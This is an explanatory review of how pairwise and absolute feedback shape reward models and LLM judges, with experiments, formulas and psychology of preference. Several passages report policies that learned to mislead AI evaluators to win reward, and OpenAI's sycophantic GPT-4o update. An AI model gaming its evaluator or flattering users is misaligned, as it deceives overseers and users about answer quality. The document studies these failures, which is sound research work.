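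With a scoring judge, an answer's reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score. With a comparing judge, it was the share of the other answers in its group that the answer beat (its Borda count within the group), so it depended on what else the policy had written.

The policies' behavior depended more on whether the judge reasoned before its verdict than on whether it scored or compared answers. When judges did not reason first, policies in both formats learned to get favorable verdicts from them, but the gold-standard judge's ratings of the answers eventually fell. When judges reasoned first, the gold-standard judge also came to rate the policies highly. However, these policies had learned to mislead AI evaluators about the quality of their answers, using partly different methods in the two formats.

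The researchers also tested two of the policies on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Both policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Trained against a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3, for reference | 92.4% | 86.8% |

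Both policies were exploiting the evaluator, so the 47-point gap on hard prompts measures how well they misled it, not whether comparisons teach a model to give better answers. The comparing judge had 8 billion parameters and the scoring judge 4 billion, which could explain some of the gap. The benchmark also consists of comparisons, which favors a policy trained to win them, much as in the best-of-64 experiment.

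Training against the comparing judge took roughly six times as long as training against the scoring judge on the same hardware. A group of eight answers needs eight scores but contains 28 pairs to compare. Because of the extra time, Liu and colleagues did not run larger experiments with comparing judges.

Their results also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy it trains. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did scored 85.9. Yet the gold-standard judge ended up rating the policies trained by the first judge low and those trained by the second high. Finding that two reward models are equally accurate is therefore not enough to conclude that they would train similar policies.

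### Do comparisons give a better reward?

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) varied how many answers the judge saw at once, but always had it give scores. This is close to the test the evaluability hypothesis calls for. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote eight answers to each prompt and also acted as the judge. It scored the answers alone, in pairs or in groups of three. In a version of the paired format that took less compute, the researchers picked one answer at random and paired each of the others with it. An answer's reward was the average of its scores.

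| What the judge saw | Sets to judge per prompt | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs with one shared answer | 7 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 28 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

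Scoring all pairs gave better results on every benchmark than scoring answers alone. The difference on hard prompts is larger than the reported margins of error, which are below one point. On creative writing, the margins overlap.

Answers shown alongside others were also scored more often. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so every answer received 14 scores when all pairs were compared, but only one when the judge saw it alone. Averaging 14 scores removes a lot of noise, even if the judge weighs qualities the same way in both formats. With one shared answer, most answers received only two scores, and the advantage over scoring alone fell to between 0.9 and 1.5 points. A fairer test would score each answer alone 14 times and average the results. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both compare answers too, so the experiment never tested the policies with an absolute evaluation.

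Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, compared rewards on questions with known answers. They studied models that memorise an answer and then make up reasoning to justify it. To create this problem, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B mostly on final answers to maths or medical questions. They then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards and measured average accuracy across several tests.

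| Reward | Trained on maths | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, no judge | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| A judge scores each solution alone | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| A judge compares the model's solutions | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| A judge compares each solution with one written knowing the answer | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Training a model on comparisons of its own solutions worked slightly better than training it on scores of them, but rewarding correct answers worked better than either. In medicine, the comparison-trained model averaged 2.1 points higher than the score-trained model, mostly because of one set of health questions on which it scored 52.9% and the score-trained model 41.1%. Without that set, the averages differ by less than a tenth of a point.

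The last row shows a larger effect, from a method called HIPPO. The model also writes solutions after seeing the correct answer, and an ordinary solution earns the judge's reward only if it tends to beat these. The solutions written with the answer in view give the judge a clear example of reasoning made to fit a known answer. In medicine, HIPPO raised accuracy by 5.5 points over comparing ordinary solutions with each other. The choice of what to compare an answer with can evidently matter more than whether the judge compares at all.

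### Changing only how the model learns from the feedback

Annotators for Wang and colleagues scored and compared the same answers, which allowed a comparison of reward models with matched data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B in both ways and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers a higher reward. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. A standard Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%, and a version that used the strength of each preference reached 92.7%. Its loss was:

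loss = −m log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where m is 1 if the annotators found the preferred answer slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Since annotators had both answers in view when they gave scores, this conclusion covers the response scale and the loss but not the display.

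The two kinds of feedback also complemented each other. A reward model trained first on scores and then on comparisons reached 93.7%. Replacing the comparisons with pairs derived from the scores gave 92.9%, no better than training on scores alone. The direct comparisons therefore contained some information that the scores lacked.

Other attempts to compare the two losses have had mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that a developer already has scores and can fit either the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. Each score has a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt:

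score = f(x, y) + b(x) + random error

Here f(x, y) is how good answer y is for prompt x, and b(x) is an amount added to the score of every answer to that prompt. For example, raters might be more generous with cooking questions than with tax questions.

This can create a false preference. Suppose that raters give every cooking answer a 6 and every tax answer a 4, whatever its tone. Suppose also that 80% of the cooking answers are friendly but only 20% of the tax answers are, and that there are equally many of each. The average scores are then:

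friendly answers = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

other answers = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

A simple reward model whose only input is tone, trained on absolute scores, would give friendliness 1.2 points, even though friendliness never raised a score. A model trained on score differences between answers to the same prompt would give it no points, because those differences are all zero. The two losses would therefore instil different values from the same feedback. The effect should be smaller in practice, because a large reward model can identify the topic and adjust for it.

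Fitting differences can also make the estimates less stable. Subtracting one noisy score from another adds their errors together, and if nearly all the answers to a prompt are friendly, few pairs provide any information about friendliness. Lee and colleagues prove that neither loss is always better for linear reward models, which add up weighted features of an answer. Whether removing the error caused by b(x) outweighs the added instability depends on how much the answers to each prompt differ.

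Developers can also train a policy directly on absolute labels. The method of Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. It draws on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky describe how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Training tries to increase the following values:

value of a desirable answer = λ_D × σ( β(r − z) )

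value of an undesirable answer = λ_U × σ( β(z − r) )

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of giving the answer to the starting model's. The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer make undesirable answers count for more than desirable ones. Training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely, without needing a second answer to the same prompt.

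Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains on pairs, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But in the main comparison they made the labels by splitting pairs, labelling the preferred answer "desirable" and the other "undesirable". The judgements were still comparisons, and only the loss had changed. If both answers about a medicine are dangerous, splitting the pair labels the less dangerous one as desirable, though someone who judged it alone might have rejected it. KTO's results show that a model can learn well from labels on single answers, but not what it would learn from people who see only one answer.

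### Equal quality can hide different values

A win rate combines every quality into one number. Two policies could each beat a baseline 45% of the time, one because its answers are more accurate and the other because they are warmer. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only win rates, and suggest that future work test how the format affects harmfulness and invented facts. None of the training experiments described above compared matched policies on such qualities individually, but some provide partial evidence.

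RewardBench has a safety category that tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to an answer that complies with an unsafe request. In the HelpSteer2 comparison, the score-trained model got 94.6% of these right and the standard Bradley-Terry model got 90.5%. This gap is weak evidence that the two formats instill different values, because changing the loss within the pairwise format made as much difference. Another Bradley-Terry model, trained with a loss that required a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences, also got 94.6%. These figures are also for reward models, and Liu and colleagues found that a policy can turn out very differently from what a judge's accuracy suggests.

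Length is easier to measure in the trained models themselves. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B on their comparison data with several algorithms, and reported the average length of its answers to a set of test questions. Before training, the answers averaged 1,729 characters. Standard DPO shortened them to 1,502. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, used the same reward model, which was trained on scores and then comparisons. PPO lengthened the answers to 1,843 characters and REINFORCE to 2,200, a difference that can't come from the feedback. Researchers who changed the algorithm along with the format could easily mistake one effect for the other.

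The results of Aggarwal and colleagues allow a rough check of the prediction that answer length matters more in pairwise comparisons than in absolute ratings. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and one adjusted to remove the benefit of longer answers. The gap between them indicates how much a model gains from length.

| What the judge saw in training | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
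| Nothing (before training) | 39.2% | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| One answer | 46.2% | 40.1% | 6.1 |
| Pairs with one shared answer | 42.8% | 41.0% | 1.8 |
| All pairs | 49.2% | 43.9% | 5.3 |
| All groups of three | 48.1% | 42.0% | 6.1 |

If judges had rewarded length more in comparisons, the gap should be larger for pairs than for single answers. The gap is instead slightly smaller for all pairs and much smaller for pairs with a shared answer. The differences are small and come from one small model, and the adjustment is only an estimate, but they give no sign that training on comparisons made this model rely more on length.

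Annotators' stated reasons are not a reliable guide to values either. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify annotators' explanations of their choices. Annotators discussed length or level of detail in about 24% of explanations, style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in 6%, and agreement with the user or similarity to the user's writing in 1%. The instructions told annotators to focus on substance, which may have affected both their explanations and their choices.

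Liu and colleagues came closest to observing behaviour directly. They read more than 100 answers from a policy trained against a judge that scored answers, and found that it consistently misled the evaluator. Their example from the policy trained against a judge that compared answers showed a related tendency. Misleading the evaluator counts as a value in the sense used here, so both formats instilled it.

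Whitfill and Slocum measured substance and style separately, but both of their models learned from feedback on answers shown side by side. Their study shows that the response scale can affect what a model favours, but it does not test the effect of showing each answer on its own.

### Thumbs up and flattery

Thumbs-up ratings are a form of absolute feedback, and they can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days after users noticed that the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can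 favour agreeable answers.

This may seem to conflict with the finding that a flattering tone swayed AI judges less when they scored answers than when they compared them, but ChatGPT users are rating compliments addressed to them, whereas AI judges and paid annotators read compliments meant for someone else. Users who see only one answer also have no plainer version beside it that might help them notice the flattery. And since rating is optional, the ratings come disproportionately from people with a reason to click.

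The episode shows that absolute feedback doesn't reliably prevent a model from learning to flatter, but not that it is worse than pairwise feedback in this respect. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and didn't report the effect of the ratings alone. It also didn't train a second model on the same users' choices between two answers, and those users might well have picked the flattering answer too.

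OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness to the best-of-64 evaluation. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different users, people seemed to like the new version. Those users judged one version without seeing the other, much like the users whose ratings had helped train the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and later said it would add one.

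## Which judgement is closer to what people value?

When a comparison favours one answer and separate scores favour the other, a developer has to decide which result to trust. Psychologists have defended both. A comparison can show what an option lacks, which helps a judge who wants to make the correct decision. Judging one option at a time is closer to how people live with what they have chosen, so it may better predict their satisfaction. On some questions, people may not have a settled preference that either method could measure.

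### The case for comparing

The simplest argument for joint evaluation is that it supplies missing information. For example, the students in Hsee's study gave a dictionary's entry count much more weight when they had a second dictionary to compare it with. A comparison may also stop people from relying on stereotypes.

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012; published in *Management Science* in 2016) tested the second idea with a hiring game at Harvard. The 180 "employees" did two rounds of either a maths task (adding up sets of five two-digit numbers) or a word-search puzzle. Each of the 554 "employers" then saw either one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10 in the first round, or a man and a woman, one with a 9 and the other with a 10. Employers were told each candidate's gender and that the average first-round score was 10. They could hire a candidate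 they had seen or take a random one from the pool, and they earned $1 for every correct answer their employee gave in the second round.

First-round scores predicted second-round scores well on both tasks, and gender did not help predict them. Yet when employers saw one candidate at a time for the maths task, they were more likely to hire a man who had scored 9 than a woman who had scored 10.

| Candidate for the maths task | Hired when seen alone | Hired when the two appeared together |
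|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Across both tasks, 51% of employers who saw a below-average candidate alone hired that person, compared with 8% of those who saw two candidates. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because random choice would lead employers to hire a given candidate half the time when they saw one and a third of the time when they saw two. Employers who turned down a lone candidate also had to take a chance on someone from the pool, so hiring someone who scored 9 could be reasonable caution, but caution can't explain why employers who saw one candidate preferred the weaker man to the stronger woman.

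Bohnet and colleagues also ran a version in which employers saw one candidate's second-round score, so they didn't have to predict it. In maths, 41% of employers shown a woman hired her, and 35% of those shown a man hired him. This suggests that employers in the main experiment were mistaken about how women would perform and did not simply dislike hiring them. The researchers suggest that comparing candidates either makes people reason more carefully or gives them evidence against the stereotype.

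The closest thing to a stereotype about AI answers is the assumption that confident answers are accurate, which the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues seemed to make. The hiring result may not carry over to this assumption, because employers only had to see which candidate had the higher score, and AI answers don't come with accuracy scores. In the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone swayed AI judges more when they compared answers than when they rated each one separately, even though they could have checked whether the answers followed the formatting instructions. Comparison seems to weaken a stereotype when it makes better evidence easy to use, and may strengthen it when that evidence takes work to find.

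### The case for judging one at a time

People often compare several options and then live with the one they chose, as when they buy a house. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* gives the example of voters, who compare two candidates for president but then judge the winner's performance on its own.

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that comparing options leads people to overestimate how much some differences will matter to them. They call this overestimate distinction bias. Someone who sees only one option can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad, so their satisfaction rises sharply when a quality goes from bad to good and changes little otherwise. Someone who compares options notices every difference in degree and expects to keep noticing it.

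In the first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group rated how they would feel about each of four sales figures, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each rated only one of the figures.

| Copies sold | Rated with the other figures | Rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
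| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies sold to 240 added 5.2 points for people who saw all the figures and 0.7 for people who saw one. The pattern reversed for going from no sales to 80, which added 1.7 points for people who saw all the figures and 5 for people who saw one. So comparing outcomes can lead people to underestimate how different failure and modest success feel.

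People who rate four figures on one scale will probably spread their answers out, so a 3.34 for selling 80 books may not mean that they expected to be unhappy. *Distinction Bias* also describes a study with real choices and real experiences, whose results are harder to explain this way.

In that study, 243 students in China could either recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some chose for themselves, and others chose for fellow students who would never know about the other option. In both groups, 65% chose the failure with the larger chocolate. Two further groups were each assigned one of the tasks. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who recalled a success rated their experience at 2.41, and those who recalled a failure at −0.71.

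The next table shows where people choosing for others went wrong by comparing their predictions with what people given a single option felt.

| Difference in happiness | Predicted after comparing | Felt with one option |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a success instead of a failure | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Eating the larger chocolate instead of the smaller | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Hsee and Zhang reject the explanation that most people slightly preferred the larger chocolate while a minority strongly preferred the happier memory. That split could make votes and averages disagree, as they did about the joke, but it doesn't account for the error about the chocolate. When Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which option would make others happier, 66% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. The choosers were apparently trying to maximise happiness but predicted it badly.

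People who saw only one option predicted their own experience much better. Just before starting, those assigned the success predicted a rating of 2.52 and later reported 2.41, while those assigned the failure predicted −0.65 and later reported −0.71. This result is the most direct support for using separate evaluation to predict satisfaction.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, repeated two of the distinction bias experiments in 2021. The poem-book result replicated, but FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed.

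Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose in the same way that they will experience the result. Someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, since the guests will. They make an exception for choices that aim at something other than the chooser's enjoyment. For example, a college admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should compare applicants.

### Why neither is reliable in general

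Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that comparing options isn't necessarily better than judging them separately, even though it offers more information. When people judge an option on its own, they may ignore a quality that matters because they can't evaluate it. When they compare options, they may give too much weight to a quality that hardly affects their lives because the difference is easy to see. Which method is better depends on whether the goal is to satisfy consumers, prevent discrimination, deter wrongdoing or something else. Sunstein thinks a wider "global" evaluation would sometimes be much better than either, but often isn't feasible.

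A seller can take advantage of both methods, as Sunstein explains in a passage quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. If customers will see only one product, the seller should advertise a strength that they can judge without a comparison, such as an intact cover, and state any weakness in terms that they can't, such as 0.01% distortion. If customers will compare products, the seller should stress a difference that sounds important, whether or not it is. Marginal Revolution, another economics blog, gives the hypothetical example of a computer maker that boasts of 1.073 billion screen colours against a rival's 16.7 million but says little about its battery, which lasts six hours instead of eight.

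That post still favors having all the information and deciding what matters, while admitting that this may be a bias. The chocolate study is a reason to doubt this preference, because the choosers knew both tasks and saw both chocolates, and most still picked the option that made people less happy.

Expertise doesn't fully prevent preference reversals either. In an experiment on baseball cards that Sunstein discusses, inexperienced traders who saw only one package offered more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones. Those who saw both packages offered more for the larger one. Experienced traders showed the same reversal, but it was weaker.

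A model in training is in a position like the seller's, although it can mislead without intending to. Training makes whatever earns a higher reward more common. If judges see one answer at a time, a pleasant tone can earn reward while an omission goes unpenalised. If they compare answers, an extra heading or a longer list of tips can win. These are predictions based on the incentives, but in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, a model trained on paired answers did not gain more from length than one trained on answers scored alone.

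### Applying the arguments to AI answers

Most chatbot users see one answer to a question, so Hsee and Zhang's advice favours scoring answers separately to predict satisfaction. Of the two answers about rice, only answer B has a cheerful closing line and advice to cool the rice quickly. The argument works well for the cheerful line, which a judge comparing the answers may reward even though a user who got A would not miss it. It works less well for the cooling advice, because that user wouldn't miss it either but might leave the rice out all evening and fall ill.

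The distinction bias concerns differences that people don't notice once they have only one option. Such differences hardly matter for enjoyment, but they can matter a great deal for safety or accuracy. A developer who wants correct answers is more like the admissions officer than the speaker buyer in another of Hsee and Zhang's examples, who chose an ugly pair of loudspeakers for their slightly better sound and soon moved them to the basement. A pairwise choice also records only that B won, so a reward model can't learn from this pair alone whether B won because of the cooling advice or the cheerful line.

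The argument from satisfaction has other gaps. Some users can compare answers because they ask for a second one, put the same question to another chatbot, or remember earlier answers from regular use. Raters usually don't act on the advice they score. The students who predicted their feelings accurately were about to spend a few minutes on a simple task, whereas bad advice about a contract may take months to cause trouble. Matching the user's situation also doesn't guarantee a good result, since OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well with users who saw only one version.

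Whether comparisons improve correctness depends on what is wrong with the answer. A second answer reveals an omission if it includes the missing point, but it reveals an error only if it differs on that point and the judge can work out which answer is right.

In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations that ended in different answers to the same question, using background material to judge them. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%. People who compare answers with reference material can therefore detect some of the difference in correctness. But the AI judge could be wrong too, and no group judged the answers one at a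 time, so the study can't show that comparing helped.

Song and colleagues' study of professional translators is better evidence. In one of two language pairs, the translators found more accuracy errors when they judged translations side by side. They had the original text and the skill to check against it, whereas the crowdworkers who missed many errors in assertive answers rarely seem to have checked. Comparison seems to help with correctness mainly when the judge is able and willing to check.

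Comparisons also don't always exaggerate small differences in a consistent direction. Ghosh and colleagues measured how easy it was to tell two models' outputs apart for a given prompt, and found that people's preferences were more consistent when the outputs were more distinct. When two answers are nearly the same, much of the result may be noise. The distinction bias is a greater danger when a difference is easy to see but trivial, such as 12 tips instead of 10, because judges may all favour the same answer.

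### What if there is no settled preference?

Both arguments assume that people already have a preference and that one method measures it better. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued from the evidence that people often have no such preference. He held that when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people form a preference while answering the question, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

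Some of that evidence comes from reversals between choosing and pricing bets. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the bet they were more likely to win set a higher selling price on the other one. Matching tasks, in which people fill in a missing figure, gave a similar result. In a road safety study, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, but only 4% of answers to the matching task implied the same preference.

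Slovic compares these methods to a pan balance, which compares two stones, and a sliding scale, which weighs each one. If the instruments give conflicting results, one of them is faulty, because each stone has a weight that doesn't depend on how it is measured. When a person's choice and price conflict, there may be no such independent value to show which is right. Researchers say that people "overprice" the unlikely bet, but Slovic points out that this label doesn't make the choice their true preference.

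A reversal between pairwise and absolute feedback shows that at least one judgement depends on the method, but not which one is biased. Hsee and Zhang make a similar point about the older experiments on joint and separate evaluation. To show that people have made a mistake, a researcher needs a standard outside the two judgements. The hiring game used second-round scores as that standard, and the chocolate study used reported happiness. The dictionary experiment had none, so it can't show whether $27 or $20 was the better price for the dictionary with the torn cover.

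Some preferences are more settled than others. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with a professor's grade from A to D, students gave almost the same ratings whether they saw one grade or all four, because they already knew what each grade meant to them. Some constructed preferences are plainly mistaken. People who offered more for 7 ounces of ice cream than others did for 8 would presumably not defend that ranking, since the ice cream was the same. Economists eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may help people settle on a preference, though they may also just learn to avoid the penalty.

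Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which people gave the same AI answer different scores, and sorted them by likely cause. In 25, there was nothing in the answer to have an opinion about. In 14, people seemed to have constructed their preference. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers accept that a constructed preference can be useful for training, since someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

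If the question helps create the preference, choosing a feedback format partly means choosing which preference to create. Slovic quotes advice that designers of environmental policy surveys should act as architects who build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists who dig up an existing one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) openly takes the architect's approach. It reports that changing only the question could shift people's preferences towards the pattern that a training method assumes, and so improve the learned reward, though the effect varied with the setting. This makes the data easier to learn from, but it can't show that the assumed pattern was right.

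A constructed preference can also persist after a person has answered the question. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap the option a person chose and the person often fails to notice. The swaps influenced which faces people later preferred, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this concern to AI systems, because people who use a chatbot every day may come to like the kind of answer it gives. A developer who measures only whether users approve can't tell whether the model learned what users wanted or changed what they wanted.

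## Which format should be used for which purpose?

Absolute feedback suits purposes that need a fixed standard, such as a safety limit, while pairwise feedback suits qualities that vary by degree, such as style. For factual accuracy, a trustworthy reference answer probably matters more than the format. Some developers now combine the two formats by having a judge score two answers side by side and pick the better one.

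### What developers use

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on how it trained one of its open models, describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A scalar reward model, such as a Bradley-Terry model, returns only a number. NVIDIA chose the generative kind because recent research had found that it generalises better and is harder for a policy to exploit.

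The reward model sees a conversation and two answers. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then rates the comparison from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it on public preference data and synthetic safety examples, using this reward:

R = −10 × F − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in comparison|

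F is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. The reward model therefore has to learn the level of each answer as well as the winner.

If both answers get the same score, the comparison breaks the tie, which keeps preferences that whole-number scores would lose. For example, if two answers score 4 and the comparison rating is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5, because each score moves by the distance between the rating and 3.5.

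The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. An answer's reward is its average score from its two comparisons, so a mediocre answer may receive a higher reward between two poor answers than between two excellent ones.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs for a later model to get a better training signal. In both projects, the judge saw two answers at a time, though other developers may work differently.

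A second approach scores each answer alone against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt before training began. An AI judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the weighted average is the rubric score, s_r. Short programs check requirements such as word limits, and the share that the answer passes is s_c. The judge also gives an overall score, s_g, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When a prompt has requirements that code can check, the reward is:

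reward = (s_r + s_c + α × s_g) / (2 + α)

Here α sets the weight of the overall score. Suppose an answer about rice meets three of four equally weighted criteria, breaks its word limit and gets 8 out of 10 overall. With α at 1, its reward is (0.75 + 0 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.52.

Developers can also use rubrics in comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a judge uses a rubric to compare long research reports, and each report's reward is based on its share of wins. *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that better rubrics improve what the judge assesses, but that the choice between scoring and comparing still affects the reward.

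### Giving the judge a standard

A reference answer could help a judge who sees one AI answer at a time, just as knowing the range of distortion helped Hsee's participants judge a single CD player.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five sets of answer pairs that people had judged. Eleven open models judged the same pairs with and without a reference answer written by GPT-4o. The table shows how often the models agreed with the people.

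| Judges | Format | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | Comparing | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| 11 open models | Scoring alone, 1 to 5 | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Scoring alone, 1 to 5 | 80.0% | 81.7% |

With a reference answer, the open models were slightly better at scoring single answers than they had been at comparing pairs without a reference. But the reference improved scoring and comparing by similar amounts. If it only replaced the missing second answer, it should have improved scoring much more. It probably also shows weak judges what a correct answer contains, which would explain why the stronger judges gained less.

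The judge also needs instructions for using the reference. With an older prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on using it, the judge's accuracy in comparisons was only 74.0%. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference, it was 73.7%, so better instructions account for a little of the improvement.

References also improved trained models. Shi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B compare its own answers, then trained it on the results. Judging with references raised its score from 67.5% to 73.1% on AlpacaEval and from 53.8% to 58.7% on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.9 and 2.3 points on the same benchmarks.

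However, a reference can also instil values. Judges had instructions to discourage content that went beyond the reference. If the reference about rice contained only "three to four days", a judge following those instructions would mark answer B down for its useful advice on cooling. Over many prompts, a policy could learn the length and tone of the references along with their facts.

A rubric avoids this by listing what an answer needs without supplying a model answer, though it helps only with omissions that its writer anticipated. The judge also has to apply the rubric properly, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a judge to do so. Several frontier models first apply each rubric, and the median of their marks becomes the target. For criteria that a program can verify, the training checks whether the judge extracted the right value from the answer.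 For vaguer criteria, it checks how much credit the judge gave.

Scale anchors, which are examples of what each score means, should reduce differences between strict and lenient raters but may not remove them. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, experts could consult example paintings for every score from 1 to 5 while they rated, but some still scored much more strictly than others.

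### Safety limits

A safety limit has to hold for every answer, regardless of what that answer is compared with. Developers should therefore define the limit in writing and collect absolute labels on single answers. In a pairwise comparison, a rater can rank two dangerous answers about a medicine without recording that both are dangerous.

The closest test is *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, a study by Huawei researchers. They made the comparisons by rewriting an answer so that its label flipped while its style, length and topic stayed the same. The table shows F1 scores for the two criteria closest to safety.

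| Training data | Criminality | Safety leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| Comparisons only | 68.3 | 79.7 |
| Single answers only | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Both | 91.3 | 89.6 |

The judge learned little about where the limit was from comparisons alone, but comparisons helped when combined with labels on single answers. The test used single answers, which gave an advantage to judges trained on them.

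A developer could use a reward model trained on comparisons to rank answers, but would still need labels on single answers to set a cut-off between safe and unsafe ones. In figures that Weng and colleagues collected, Skywork-RM-v2-8B, a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs, scored 96.7 on the safety part of RewardBench v2, while the best version of their rubric-based reward scored 92.2. This result seems to favour comparisons, but the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, not whether one cut-off separates safe answers from unsafe ones across prompts.

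### Checkable instructions

Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, don't need human or AI judges. For other instructions, scoring each answer separately against a checklist is the safer default for weaker judges, because comparing answers makes them more likely to reward an impressive one that ignores the instruction.

Weng and colleagues' results support the use of rubrics and code. Accuracy on the precise instructions in RewardBench v2 rose from 34.4% to 53.8% with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, and from 61.8% to 71.0% with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These gains come from the rubric, the code checks and the overall score together, and the judges also benefited from rubrics written by GPT-5.

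The case for scoring instead of comparing is weaker when the judge has a good reference. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer looks more impressive, the open models tested by Shi and colleagues were right 65.0% of the time when scoring without references and 61.7% when comparing without them. With references, they were right 71.7% of the time when scoring and 74.9% when comparing. Analysing each answer alone before comparing them, as PREPAIR does, can also protect a weak judge.

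### Factual accuracy

For factual accuracy, the judge needs a source or a reliable reference and should have to check each answer against it. A comparison can then help. Song and colleagues found that translators who had the original text noticed more errors when they saw translations side by side, though only in one of two language pairs. Without anything to check against, a comparison may reward the more confident answer.

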